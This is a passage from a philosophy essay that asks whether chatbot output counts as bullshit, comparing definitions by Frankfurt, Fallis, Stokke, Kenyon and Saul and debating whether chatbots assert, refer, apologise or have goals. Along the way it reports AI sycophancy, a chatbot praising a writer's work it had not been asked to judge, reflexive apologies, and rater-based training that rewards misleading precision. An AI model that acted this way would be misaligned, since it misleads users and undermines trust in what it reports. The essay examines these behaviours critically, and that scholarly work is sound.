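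Frankfurt could reply that the candidate cares about truth only as a means of getting away with her answer, just as the press officer checks her figures only because reporters will. But most liars also care about truth only as a means to something else. As Kenyon and Saul remark, a criminal who lies on the witness stand cares fundamentally about staying out of jail. If this kind of concern keeps the liar from being indifferent to truth, it should do the same for the candidate. If it doesn't, ordinary liars are indifferent to truth too, and Frankfurt's contrast between lying and bullshitting disappears.

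*What's Wrong with Bullshit* (2024) raises the same kind of objection. It says the most prominent philosophical accounts fail to cover what it calls truth-tracking bullshit, such as graphs that are literally true but present their data deceptively. An analyst who starts the vertical axis at 95 per cent to make a small rise look enormous may have taken care to get every number right.

These cases show that a speaker can bullshit without being indifferent to the truth of each sentence, but they don't establish what bullshitting is. Fisher (2024) lists Carson among the philosophers who doubt that any single definition covers everything people call bullshit. Others instead locate the fault in the speaker's evidence, her attitude to the conversation or how she treats her listeners.

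### Speaking without adequate evidence

In work from 2009 and 2012, the philosopher Don Fallis proposed that bullshitting is saying something without adequate evidence for it. This definition covers the politician who knows nothing about the town and the salesman who has never looked at the brakes. It also explains why bullshit can be true, since people with no evidence sometimes guess right.

The definition is too broad. A man who trusts horoscopes may tell a friend that she will meet someone in June. He has poor evidence, but he believes what he says and wants her to know it, so he is mistaken rather than bullshitting. We could require that the speaker be careless about evidence, not just lack it. That would exclude him if he has tried his best, but it would also bring back the question of whether something that cannot take care can be careless.

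The definition is also too narrow, because it excludes the evasive candidate, who has excellent evidence for each of her claims. Johnson's newspaper column on the 2016 Brexit referendum suggests a different problem. Kenyon and Saul report that he wrote one column for leaving the European Union and one against, and decided at the last minute which to publish. On the generally accepted account, he chose the one he thought would help his career. A writer who did that could have had good evidence for the column he published, but Kenyon and Saul would still call him a bullshitter because he didn't choose it on the basis of that evidence.

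### Indifference toward the question under discussion

Fallis later worked out a different account with Stokke. They treat conversation as a cooperative inquiry. The participants have a common ground, made up of what they jointly accept, and at any point there is a question under discussion, which they are trying to answer together. They usually break a large question into smaller ones. In Whitcomb's simplified version of their definition, to bullshit is to try to add something to the common ground without caring whether it is a true answer to the question under discussion.

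Suppose Ana and Leo are at a party late on a Sunday, deciding whether Ana should take the bus home or call a taxi. She asks whether the last bus has gone. Leo looks at the timetable and says it leaves at eleven. They both accept this, so it becomes part of the common ground, and they can return to the larger question of how she should get home.

Suppose Leo wants Ana to stay, and tells her that the last bus has gone when he knows it hasn't. He is lying, but he isn't indifferent to the question, because he wants it to have a particular answer. If he has no idea when the buses run and, to sound like someone who knows the city, says that the last one never leaves before eleven, he is bullshitting. He might also say, correctly and with some confidence, that the city has cut its Sunday services and that its drivers are very punctual. Then he cares that each sentence is true, but not whether either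 tells Ana what she asked. The account, unlike Frankfurt's, therefore counts Carson's evasive speaker as a bullshitter.

Whitcomb adds that a speaker can put something into the common ground without stating it. In one example, someone praises Billy as a philosophy student, and another teacher pauses for a long time and says that Billy's written work has good penmanship. The remark may be true, and she may care that it is, but it implies that Billy is bad at philosophy. If she doesn't care whether he is, she is bullshitting by implication.

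Louise's umbrella is harder for this account. She opens a small inquiry about the weather in Chicago and wants Tom to accept one answer to it, so she isn't indifferent to the question, and the account says that she is only lying. Yet it would be natural for Tom to say, "You're just saying that to sell the umbrella." In their 2025 paper, Stokke and Fallis explore a test that takes this complaint seriously. A speaker fails to be guided by the truth if both of these hold:

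1. If she believed the claim, she would make it for certain reasons.
2. If she believed the claim was false, she would make it for the same reasons.

Louise would say that it is always raining, whether or not she believed it, because she wants to sell the umbrella, so by this test she is bullshitting. Stokke and Fallis contrast her with Jerry, who wants to stay home and watch television, and gets out of Ben's dinner invitation by saying that he is eating with his mother. If he had really been eating with his mother, he would have said so because it was true, so by the same test he is lying but not bullshitting. They acknowledge that Louise, too, might have wanted to inform Tom if she had believed her own story. They answer that this depends on her state of mind, and that they are imagining a saleswoman to whom the weather never matters.

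Whitcomb's main examples are a problem for any account based only on what the speaker adds to the conversation. A philosopher asks a question after a talk only to look clever, and doesn't care whether the answer is true. A lawyer whose clients have often lied to him asks a new one whether she is innocent, although he stopped caring about the answers years ago. Whitcomb thinks these questions are bullshit because of how the askers regard the answers, even if the questions imply nothing false. Chatbots also ask questions, often at the end of a reply, and a definition that covers only claims would exclude them.

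### Insufficient concern for the audience

Kenyon and Saul define bullshitting as speaking with a lack of concern for one's audience as truth seekers. They point out that Frankfurt explains what is wrong with the Fourth of July orator by saying that he doesn't care what his audience thinks about the founders. This indifference to the audience's beliefs fits their definition better than Frankfurt's official one. Their definition also naturally covers the evasive candidate, who cares about her facts but not about the voters' wish to know what she will do. Kotzee describes a basic view of assertion on which telling someone a truth does that person a favour, because true beliefs are usually useful. A bullshitter in Kenyon and Saul's sense talks as if he is doing his listeners this favour but doesn't care whether he is.

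The orator watches his listeners closely and wants their approval, but he is unconcerned about them as people who might want to find something out. The definition separates these two kinds of concern. A speaker can also treat several audiences differently in a single remark. Kenyon and Saul think that when Trump promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19, before there was clear evidence for or against it, he meant to please his supporters and provoke his opponents. Whether he hid what he was doing, or wanted to be believed, may therefore depend on the listener.

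Jerry's excuse suggests the definition is too broad. He shows no more concern than Louise does for his listener's interest in the truth, so his lie, like most everyday lies, seems to count as bullshit. Kenyon and Saul accept some overlap between lying and bullshitting, since they want their account to include bald-faced lies. But anyone who thinks Jerry is merely lying will want a narrower definition.

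### What each account asks of a mind

Fisher observes that all these accounts assume bullshitters have mental states. But they don't all require the same ones, and some could apply to a system without attitudes if we read them generously. The table doesn't cover whether such a system can say anything at all.

| Account | What it needs | Could a system without attitudes satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
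| Frankfurt, with concealment | An intention that the audience believe the speaker is trying to tell the truth | No |
| Carson's evasive speaker | A wish to avoid a question, and a concern to say only true things | No, though its text might be accurate and fail to answer the question |
| Fallis on evidence | Nothing mental, if a lack of evidence is enough | Yes, if lacking evidence is enough; no, if it must be careless about evidence |
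| Stokke and Fallis on inquiry | An attempt to get something accepted, without caring whether it truly answers the question | No, unless producing text that users tend to accept counts as an attempt |
| The test of reasons in Stokke and Fallis | Beliefs, and reasons for speaking | No, unless we replace its beliefs and reasons with the information and processes that produce its output |
| Kenyon and Saul on the audience | A lack of concern, and perhaps the capacity for concern | Yes, if a mere lack is enough; otherwise no |

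The evidence account seems the most promising for a system without a mind, but it depends on what counts as evidence. If evidence consists of things the speaker knows or believes, a system without attitudes never has any, so all its output is bullshit, even when it correctly names the capital of France. If evidence can be information the system has stored or received, the account is more useful, because an invented court case is bullshit and a well-documented capital is not. But this makes bullshitting a matter of how the system handles information, which is quite different from what Frankfurt had in mind.

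The audience account has the opposite weakness. If lacking concern for the audience is enough, then a system that cannot care meets the condition however helpful it is. Every chatbot would meet it by default, so we couldn't use the condition to decide which ones to worry about. Fisher says that a language model may automatically meet Frankfurt's requirement of indifference to the audience's beliefs, assuming it has no attitudes towards its users, and she sets the requirement aside for that reason.

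### Responding to the context without caring about it

A language model can be extremely sensitive to context without having any attitudes, since everything it writes depends on the words that came before. In Fisher's example, "The dog barks at the" may lead to "cat" or "postman". In a chat, the preceding words include everything the user and the model have written so far. A chatbot asked to explain the tides to a six-year-old will therefore give a different answer than if it were asked to explain them to a harbour pilot.

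Fisher's exchange with ChatGPT illustrates this sensitivity. In October 2023, she asked it about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. It described the misstep, the laughing onlookers and Major's good-natured smile as he climbed out. In Stokke and Fallis's terms, Fisher's question presupposed the fall, and ChatGPT treated it as part of the common ground and added to it. When Fisher entered the same prompt in November, ChatGPT answered that there was no widely known or documented incident like this. Both answers responded to her question, but only the first resembles that of a bullshitter who will say whatever keeps the conversation going.

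A system can respond to its context in this way without caring about it. An echo depends on what you shout, and a ticket machine can greet customers in whichever language they choose, but neither cares about the people it responds to. In Frankfurt's account, though, concern for the context explains why the bullshitter says one thing rather than another when the truth doesn't. Post-training can partly explain what a chatbot says in a similar way, by favouring text that suits users, and critics call models sycophantic for telling users whatever they want to hear. This makes a chatbot more like the orator than an echo is, because nobody adjusted the echo to please its listeners, but it doesn't settle whether the training gives the model an aim of its own.

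Even so, caring about people involves more than fitting one's words to them. In *Frankfurtian Bullshit 2.0*, Robison-Greene (2025) argues that chatbots care about neither truth nor people, and contrasts them with a human therapist whose advice is guided by the patient's well-being. A good therapist will sometimes say what the patient doesn't want to hear. A chatbot trained only to win approval would have no tendency to do so. If developers instead rewarded the replies that experienced therapists judged helpful, the chatbot might give unwelcome advice too. It would still not care in Frankfurt's sense, because it would have nothing invested in whether the patient got better.

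A chatbot's dependence on the prompt might explain a particular answer the way a motive explains what a bullshitter says, but it isn't an intention to hide anything. It also doesn't show that the chatbot ignores the truth, because the prompt can contain facts as well as the user's hopes. Suppose Ana pastes the Sunday timetable into a chatbot and asks when the last bus leaves, adding that she is sure it is eleven. The timetable lists it at half past nine. Either answer would depend on the prompt, but the chatbot would resemble a bullshitter only if Ana's confidence influenced its answer more than the timetable did.

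## Whether a system without intentions can say anything

The comparison with bullshitters has so far relied on the natural description of Ana's chatbot as telling her when the last bus leaves. Fisher doubts that this description is literally true. She is prepared to grant the absence reading of indifference, but she thinks a problem remains because a system without mental states isn't a speaker, and if it says nothing, it can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says.

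The wind in the trees can sound like a person saying "shhh", but it isn't asking anyone to be quiet. Stones on a beach might happen to form the word "hi", but they wouldn't be greeting anyone. Fisher adds that the rival definitions of bullshitting face the same objection. Unlike the wind and the stones, chatbots reliably answer questions with suitable sentences. This may make them speakers or only make their output more like speech.

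### Grice on meaning something

Fisher's standard for saying something goes back to the British philosopher Paul Grice, who explained meaning by what speakers intend. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, summarise his 1957 account of assertion as three intentions:

1. The speaker intends her hearer to form a certain belief.
2. She intends him to recognise that intention.
3. She intends him to form the belief partly because he recognises what she intends.

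Suppose the last bus has gone and Leo wants Ana to know. He could leave the timetable beside her coat, as if by chance. He would intend her to form a belief, but he would be hiding that intention, and he wouldn't have told her anything. If he showed her the timetable, she would see what he wanted her to believe, but the timetable would convince her no matter who held it. When he says "The last bus has gone", Ana has only his word. She believes him because she can see that he wants her to, and she assumes he knows.

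To assert something in this way, a chatbot would need intentions about what its user thinks of its intentions. This requirement is demanding for a program, and may be for people too. Williams and Bayne cite evidence that adults in conversation mostly rely on cruder shortcuts instead of reasoning about each other's mental states. Children under three can talk but may not be capable of such reasoning at all.

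Human bullshitters create another difficulty for Grice's conditions. Frankfurt's Fourth of July orator doesn't care what the crowd believes about the founders, so he doesn't intend to make them believe anything about the founders. By these conditions, he asserts nothing when he says that God guided the founders, although he is supposed to be a model bullshitter. We could require only that he intend the crowd to think *he* believes it. The orator would meet this condition, since he wants to look pious and patriotic. A system without intentions still wouldn't, because the condition requires an intention about what other people think.

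### Sentences that mean something whoever produces them

One reply to Fisher is that an English sentence has the same meaning no matter who or what produces it. For example, "The capital of France is Paris" means the same thing whether it comes from a teacher or a chatbot.

Fisher accepts a version of this. She notes that on some uses of "say", what someone says depends more on linguistic conventions than on intentions, so on those uses we can sensibly talk about what a chatbot says. But Hicks, Humphries and Slater accuse ChatGPT of bullshitting, which is an activity, and a sentence can be meaningful without anyone using it to do something. The questions printed in a phrasebook, for example, are meaningful even when nobody is asking them. The reply therefore shows that a chatbot's sentences can be meaningful, but not that the chatbot is a speaker.

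In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a language model's output has a literal meaning only if the model has certain kinds of intentions, which it cannot plausibly have. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, describes a similar argument from convention. Driving on the left is a convention because drivers could have kept to the right, but a heart doesn't follow a convention when it pumps blood, because it can't do otherwise. If meaningful speech requires following conventions, and a chatbot can only do what its program makes it do, then its output is meaningless. The Glasgow argument would then fail whether or not the chatbot is indifferent to truth, since a meaningless answer is neither true nor false.

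Mallory also reports an example from the philosopher Herman Cappelen that supports the opposite view. A man finds some writing on the ground and uses it to ask people for a quarter, then discovers that it is an accidental ink spill. Cappelen thinks it would be preposterous to conclude that the man never used it to ask for money. This seems right, but it was the man who asked for money. A chatbot's sentence might likewise become an assertion only when a person uses it to tell somebody something.

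### Whether a model's words refer

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, consider the narrower problem of whether the words in a model's output are about anything in the world. They adapt an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. At a picnic, some ants wander through the sand and leave a pattern that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same words. Luke has said something false about Peano, since it was Gödel who proved this, but the ants haven't said anything about anyone.

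Mandelkern and Linzen say that "Peano" in Luke's message refers to Peano because of the word's history. Luke picked up the name from people whose use of it goes back, through many other people, to Peano himself. This doesn't require Luke to know who Peano was. Suppose he had never heard of Peano until he read one short and mistaken article, which said only that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. If "Peano" in his message meant whoever fits that information, it would mean Gödel, and the message would be true. The message is false, so something other than Luke's information must connect the word to Peano.

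This view is called externalism because it holds that things outside the speaker's mind determine what a word refers to. Putnam and Saul Kripke are its best-known defenders. Putnam observed that people who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, partly because they rely on experts to say which trees are elms.

A language model learns from text in which people used "Peano" to refer to Peano, so its words have a history too. It has never met a mathematician or seen a tree, but Luke's case shows that this needn't matter. Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and whose only contact with the world is a text screen. If he learned to send sensible messages using the name "Peano", most people would accept that they were about Peano.

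It remains uncertain whether a model belongs to the community whose use of the word goes back to Peano. Membership may require intending to use the word as other people do. Mandelkern and Linzen think this intention could be very slight, like that of a child who talks about dogs but couldn't explain what reference is. They leave open whether a model can have it. Cappelen and Dever (2021) also apply externalism to AI in *Making AI Intelligible*, but they think its standard versions are too closely modelled on human beings, according to Mandelkern and Linzen.

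Fisher's opponents can use externalism to give a good answer to the stones example. The stones spell "hi" by coincidence, whereas a chatbot produces "Paris" because people have long used that name for that city. It is less clear what externalists should say about a court case the chatbot invented, since nobody has ever used its name for a real one. Even when a chatbot's words refer, the chatbot itself may not refer to anything by using them, just as the names in a history book refer to people although the book isn't a speaker. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish whether the words refer from whether the model does, and address only the first question.

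### Speakers in a game of make-believe

Mallory accepts that chatbot output is literally meaningless, but he doesn't think users are confused when they treat it as speech. He proposes that they are playing a game of make-believe in which a fictional character is talking to them. He takes the framework from the philosopher Kendall Walton, who calls the real objects in such games props. When an actor stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience is supposed to imagine a dagger, regardless of what the banana's grower intended. Similarly, a string of text can make it appropriate to imagine that someone has answered a question, even if nobody meant anything by it.

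Make-believe can also teach us about the real world. If someone says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, we imagine Italy as a boot to find out where Crotone is. Walton calls this prop-oriented make-believe, because we are interested in the prop, not the story. Mallory thinks we learn from chatbots in the same way. A user pretends to ask Siri, Apple's voice assistant, for the capital of Burkina Faso. Only the user is pretending, but he learns that the capital is Ouagadougou. Whether he should trust the answer depends on how the system works, since a Ouija board can support the same kind of game but doesn't give reliable answers.

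Mallory's main argument is that it is less plausible that users really believe a chatbot is a person. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was startled when his secretary began typing to it and soon asked him to leave the room. He took this as a sign of delusional thinking. Mallory points out that she had watched him build the program for months. To believe it was a person, she would have had to believe that she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and that it was mainly interested in her relationships. More likely, she was absorbed in something she knew to be unreal, as people are when they cry at a play, and wanted privacy while she typed about personal matters.

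Mallory admits that someone who argues with a bot on Twitter, thinking it is a person, is deluded and isn't playing a game. His account therefore doesn't cover the users whom chatbot text is most likely to fool. In *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, Friend and Goffin discuss make-believe in connection with chatbots built to imitate emotional sensitivity. Critics worry that users will become dependent on these chatbots.

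Williams and Bayne object that Mallory's account puts ChatGPT on the same level as a pocket calculator. Mallory accepts this. In his view, a calculator too answers questions only within a pretence, and newer chatbots are simply more convincing props. Williams and Bayne think the difference is real, and that ChatGPT comes closer than a calculator to being a language user.

The speaker in Mallory's account is fictional, so whether it is bullshitting depends on the character the user imagines. Someone who asks a chatbot for the capital of France normally imagines a well-informed assistant who is trying to help, and that character isn't bullshitting even if the answer is wrong. After finding several invented citations, the user may start to imagine a bluffer instead. Neither pretence shows that the program itself is bullshitting. If conversing with ChatGPT is partly a pretence, as Hicks, Humphries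 and Slater allow, the bullshitter may be part of the pretence.

### Whether "Paris" is an assertion

When Fisher asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it answers, "The capital of France is Paris". A person who gave that answer would be making an assertion, but philosophers disagree about why.

If asserting something means intending to inform someone in the way Grice described, the chatbot's answer is an assertion only if the chatbot has the right intentions, even if the answer is true and the user learns something from it. Williams and Bayne cite 2023 research that found internal states in language models that work somewhat like intentions. By altering such a state, researchers could start or stop a task, such as naming capital cities, across many prompts. Whether such states count as intentions depends on what it takes for a model to have goals.

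A second view defines assertion by a rule. In the best-known version, from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, the rule is that one should assert something only if one knows it. People who break the rule are still asserting, just as a footballer who handles the ball is still playing football. The view can therefore count bullshitters as making assertions, though ones they shouldn't make. But only something subject to the rule can break it. The stones on the beach aren't subject to it, so they don't break it when they spell out something false. We therefore need to ask whether ChatGPT is subject to the rule before asking whether it knows that Paris is the capital of France.

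Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that a current chatbot's answer, such as "Paris", isn't an assertion. They think that an asserter's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and that the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness may give its outputs a descriptive function, so a current chatbot might meet the first requirement, but Butlin and Viebahn think it fails the second.

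As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, we can sanction a speaker only if three things are true:

1. We keep track of how credible the speaker is.
2. The speaker is sensitive to our doing so.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and developers use people's ratings to adjust its behaviour, so a chatbot may meet the first two conditions. To show why these aren't enough, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough complaints, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to its reputation, but nobody would say it was making assertions or that pressing the button punished it. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something in itself or its surroundings, before losing credibility could be bad for it. They see little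 reason to think current chatbots are conscious or care about anything in this way.

This is awkward for the Glasgow argument, which depends on a chatbot being able to speak but not to care about anything. If Butlin and Viebahn are right, such a chatbot could assert something only if it were conscious, and Hicks, Humphries and Slater are unlikely to want to claim that it is.

The third condition may be too strict. An anonymous caller who gives the police a tip and never rings again loses nothing if they decide he is unreliable, but he has still told them something. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that he is the kind of agent who can be harmed by losing credibility. Toddlers are a harder case because, as Williams and Bayne point out, losing credibility isn't bad for a small child in any robust sense.

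Other philosophers, including Robert Brandom, connect assertion with commitment. If I tell you that Paris is the capital of France, you can expect me to give reasons for the claim, avoid contradicting it, and take it back if you show that it's wrong. This account also fits human bullshitters such as the visiting politician, who takes responsibility for a claim about the town that he couldn't defend.

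Chatbots often behave as if they had made such commitments, and Williams and Bayne find their performance impressive but far from perfect. If a user objects that the capital is Lyon, a chatbot can explain why it is Paris. But a chatbot can defend a claim without having a duty to defend it. If a false assertion by an adviser costs a client money, the client can demand an explanation and perhaps compensation. A chatbot may produce the explanation, but it has nothing to pay with, and it is hard to see what it would owe. On the commitment account, "Paris" is therefore an assertion if behaving like a committed speaker is enough, but probably not if the speaker must be answerable for what it says.

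### Someone else's assertion, or half of one

Someone other than the chatbot may be answerable for what it says. Philip Nickel compared machine speech to that of an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy a bag of flour. She says the words, but he is making the request. On this view, "Paris" might be an assertion by a company, with the chatbot as its proxy.

Comparing an AI system to a proxy works best when an organisation has endorsed the system's output in advance, as in Mitchell Green and Jan Michel's example of a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines. But when ChatGPT outputs "Paris is the capital of France", it isn't passing on a claim that someone at OpenAI decided to make. Butlin and Viebahn also distinguish a proxy who reads from a script, and so asserts nothing herself, from one who speaks freely for somebody else, which takes the abilities of an ordinary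 speaker. Comparing a chatbot to a proxy therefore either implies that it isn't a speaker or leaves open whether it has those abilities. The proxy view is more convincing for the speaking clock, whose engineers chose its words and can answer for them.

Williams and Bayne propose a compromise. They think dividing everything into speakers and non-speakers is too simple, because children learn to assert gradually. A toddler who is asked what she did today may say "zoo!" She seems to be saying that she went to the zoo, but she may only partly understand the word and have little idea of what her listener believes or of the rules for making claims. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion and say it relates to assertion roughly as toddling does to walking.

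Williams and Bayne put current chatbots in the same category. A chatbot may understand many words better than a toddler does, and it switches between informing, joking and telling stories. They also cite a 2024 study of two language models that found patterns of internal activity corresponding to the truth or falsity of statements. When the researchers shifted these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. The patterns resemble beliefs in some ways, though how closely is disputed. Williams and Bayne don't count Butlin and Viebahn's thermometer as even a proto-asserter, because it has no comparable abilities.

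Green and Michel reject the idea that one can partly perform a speech act, such as asserting, promising or betting. This seems right for bets, since a partly made bet wins nothing. But the toddler example makes it hard to believe that children begin to assert on a particular day.

Even if chatbots are proto-asserters, they may not be proto-bullshitters. If the toddler spends the day at home and says "zoo!" because it is her favourite word, she is not bullshitting, and neither was the three-year-old who reported a hundred dogs in the park. Treating a chatbot as a partial speaker would answer much of Fisher's objection, but it would not settle the earlier dispute about whether indifference requires the capacity to care.

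### Apologies

Writers including Sparrow, Koplin and Flenady called chatbot output bullshit in 2023, but most such discussions concern statements. Chatbots also apologise often, and in *Chatbot apologies*, P.D. Magnus, Alessandra Buccella and Jason D'Cruz ask what chatbots are doing when they say sorry.

In October 2024, someone told Microsoft's Copilot that one of its earlier answers had been wrong and cost him $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, that it understood how frustrating this could be and that his trust was important to it. The complaint was the first message in the conversation, so Copilot apologised before it had any details of the mistake.

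Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz compare such replies with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, the weightiest kind. Smith lists twelve typical features, including accepting responsibility for the wrong, regretting it unconditionally, recognising the victim as a moral agent and committing not to repeat it. The recorded message that apologises for keeping you on hold has almost none of these features. A chatbot's apology is longer and better suited to the occasion, but they think it carries no more weight. Smith's list describes an ideal, so an utterance can fall short of it and still be an apology. They therefore offer further arguments that a chatbot's apology isn't an apology at all.

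One argument is that apologising is an action as well as a report. Someone who apologises changes her relationship with the person she has wronged, just as an umpire who calls a player out changes the state of the game. That requires a certain standing, which a speaker could lack even if she had the beliefs needed to make assertions. Apologies also require first-person attitudes, because the speaker must regard the wrong as her own. A chatbot has learned to use "I" from other people's sentences, but a person who hears someone else say "I am angry" doesn't come to believe that she herself is angry.

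They also argue that chatbots aren't moral agents of the right kind. An apology can repair a relationship because it expresses a change of heart that should affect what the speaker does later. Many chatbots carry nothing over from one conversation to the next, and even if one does better after apologising, it isn't because the chatbot decided to improve when it apologised. Chatbots also tend to apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not they have made a mistake. Apologies made that way would be worth very little even from a person, who might at least want to smooth things over.

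Even if Mallory's appeal to make-believe works for a chatbot's statements, it doesn't work for these apologies. We can learn something about France by pretending that a chatbot has told us its capital, but an apology is about the speaker, so pretending that the chatbot is sorry teaches us nothing beyond the pretence. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz allow one exception. If a chatbot apologised more profusely for graver errors and refused to apologise when it had done nothing wrong, users could learn from its apologies how serious a mistake was.

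They hesitate to call chatbot apologies bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, because an apology can be insincere but not false. One could widen the definition, following Kenny Easwaran's work on bullshit activities. An apology reflects a view of who wronged whom, which can be accurate or inaccurate, so a speaker who apologises without caring whether that view is accurate might be bullshitting. Someone who apologised to every customer who complained would fit this description well.

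Bullshitting in the ordinary sense seems to require much less than apologising. The visiting politician doesn't have to regret anything, change his ways or have wronged anybody in the crowd. He doesn't even need a belief about the town. So arguments that a chatbot can't apologise because it lacks remorse, the ability to reform or first-person attitudes don't show that it can't bullshit.

But people can apologise without remorse too. Suppose Leo breaks a glass at the party and says he is sorry only because he wants the host to invite him again. He feels no regret, but the host accepts the apology because Leo is capable of regret. Insincere speech often requires the same abilities as sincere speech, even if the speaker doesn't use them all. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that our concept of assertion is tied to deciding whether to say what one believes. The politician has no belief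 about what made the town what it is, but he could form one and decide whether to express it. If Williams was right, a bullshitter must have these abilities even if he doesn't use them.

Whitcomb's bullshit questions raise the same problem about intentions. Someone who asks a question asserts nothing and doesn't need to believe anything about the answer, but the philosopher who asks a bullshit question after a talk is still trying to look clever. When a chatbot ends its reply with "Would you like to know more about Paris?", it is unclear whether anyone has asked a question, just as it was unclear whether anyone had answered the user's.

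## Whether language models have goals of the right kind

A philosopher who asks a bullshit question after a talk wants to look clever, but it isn't obvious that a chatbot wants anything when it ends a reply by offering to say more about Paris. This doesn't matter for soft bullshit, but hard bullshit requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda. Hicks, Humphries and Slater think ChatGPT may well have that intention.

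### The case for hard bullshit

Their argument starts from what ChatGPT is for, and in outline it runs like this:

1. ChatGPT's primary function is to imitate human speech.
2. A function points towards a result, as an intention does, so we can count this function as an intention or something close to one.
3. To succeed in the imitation, ChatGPT has to give readers the impression that they are dealing with something that has beliefs and intentions.
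4. That impression is false.
5. Therefore ChatGPT intends to mislead its readers about its agenda.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater say that ChatGPT intends to deceive us in a "robust, although perhaps not literal" sense, but they admit that their argument depends on contested views about the mind. They leave aside whether ChatGPT is conscious, autonomous or morally responsible. They see a better case for saying that it bullshits than for saying that it lies or hallucinates.

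Steps 2 and 4 are hard to reconcile. If ChatGPT's function counts as an intention, a reader who credits it with intentions is to that extent right. Hicks, Humphries and Slater write that ChatGPT tries to seem like something with an agenda when in many cases it has none, but trying to seem like something is already an agenda. The argument works better if the reader is wrong about *which* agenda ChatGPT has. She thinks it is trying to inform her, when it is only trying to sound like someone who knows. Frankfurt thinks bullshitters hide something close to this, but the description fits ChatGPT only if informing her isn't also one of its goals.

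Step 3 moves too quickly from imitating to misleading. A stage impressionist can do a prime minister's voice perfectly for an audience that knows he is an impressionist. A hoaxer who uses the same voice to phone a foreign leader fails if the leader sees through it. The two performances might be identical, but only the hoaxer needs somebody to believe something false. So if ChatGPT's function is to imitate human speech, it intends to mislead only if a reader's false belief helps to explain what it does. Hicks, Humphries and Slater appeal to its design, its training and Dennett's intentional stance as possible sources of its goals, and whether it meets this condition depends on which of them we use.

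### What the designers meant it for

A farmer puts up a scarecrow so that crows will think a man is standing in the field. The scarecrow's function is to deceive, since it works only if the crows mistake it for a man, but only the farmer intends to deceive them.

If ChatGPT gets its goals in this way, they are whatever OpenAI meant the program to do, and writers disagree about what that was. Hicks, Humphries and Slater think it was to produce text that readers can't distinguish from a person's. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) says ChatGPT seems designed to keep people talking to it. In a conversation the paper discusses, ChatGPT told a writer named Guinzburg that it would read and judge her pieces as an editor or agent would, and called one of them "stunning". It also began to plan help with a letter, although she says she never asked for writing help. A company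 that wanted to keep users talking would have some reason to let them think the program had read their work and admired it. It would also have reason to want correct answers, since few people would keep paying for a program that was usually wrong. False beliefs about the program therefore help with some of these purposes and hinder others.

*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) says that goals of this sort never belong to the system, because an agent must have an intention of its own and AI systems get their "intentions" from outside. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, similarly calls the apparent intentionality of language models "derived rather than intrinsic".

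But the origin of a goal doesn't determine whose it is. People get their liking for sugar from evolution, and an employee gets her sales target from a manager. The scarecrow lacks the farmer's goal because it does nothing differently when crows come, whereas the employee changes what she does when she falls behind. So a goal that came from outside may become a system's own if the system adjusts its behaviour to reach it.

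Some properties do pass from designer to product without any adjustment. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that ChatGPT's outputs can owe their meaning and truth-value to the intentions behind its design. Similarly, the names on a map refer to towns because the mapmaker meant them to. But a map has no agenda, and its designers' intentions alone would not give ChatGPT one either.

### What training selected for

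Hicks, Humphries and Slater compare ChatGPT's training to artificial selection, the process by which breeders produced greyhounds and seedless grapes. The American philosopher Larry Wright gave an influential account of functions in 1973 that applies to selection as well as to design. On his account, the function of a thing is to do something if two conditions hold:

1. The thing is there because it does it.
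2. Its doing it is a consequence of the thing's being there.

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping is the function and the noise is a side effect, even though doctors find it useful.

Selection can also produce functions that involve deception. Some hoverflies have the black and yellow stripes of a wasp but no sting. Birds that have learned to avoid wasps also avoid these hoverflies, so flies with more wasp-like stripes have left more offspring. The stripes are there because birds mistake the flies for wasps, so by Wright's conditions their function is to mislead birds, whether or not the fly knows it.

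The first stage of a language model's training differs from the hoverfly's history. The model's parameters have their values because those values made the actual next token more probable. No reader took part, so nobody's false belief explains why some values survived. The resulting text may sound human, but that doesn't give it a deceptive function, just as a hoverfly's stripes would have had none if no bird had ever seen them.

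Post-training is different when people rate the answers, because it can reward a model for giving a false impression. Suppose a rater compares two wrong answers about medieval taxes and prefers the one with exact figures because it sounds as if somebody had looked them up. After training on such ratings, the model writes precisely partly because precision misled raters, like the hoverfly's stripes. Munn, Magee and Arora, whom *The Polite Liar* (2025) discusses, say that this sort of training "synthesizes veracity" from users' preferences, and *Machine Bullshit* reports that it increases every form of bullshit the paper measures. Hicks, Humphries and Slater describe ChatGPT's training as practice in predicting words, which leaves out the stage that best supports their claim. But raters also prefer some answers because they are right, and training on those ratings favors correct answers.

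A selected function belongs to the system more than a design purpose does, because the developers may never have wanted it. No company sets out to build a program that makes up tax figures. But a function isn't an intention. Hicks, Humphries and Slater point out that philosophers have long explained the "intentionality" of mental states in terms of functions, but in philosophy that word means being about something. The belief that it is raining has intentionality because it is about the weather, though it isn't an intention to do anything.

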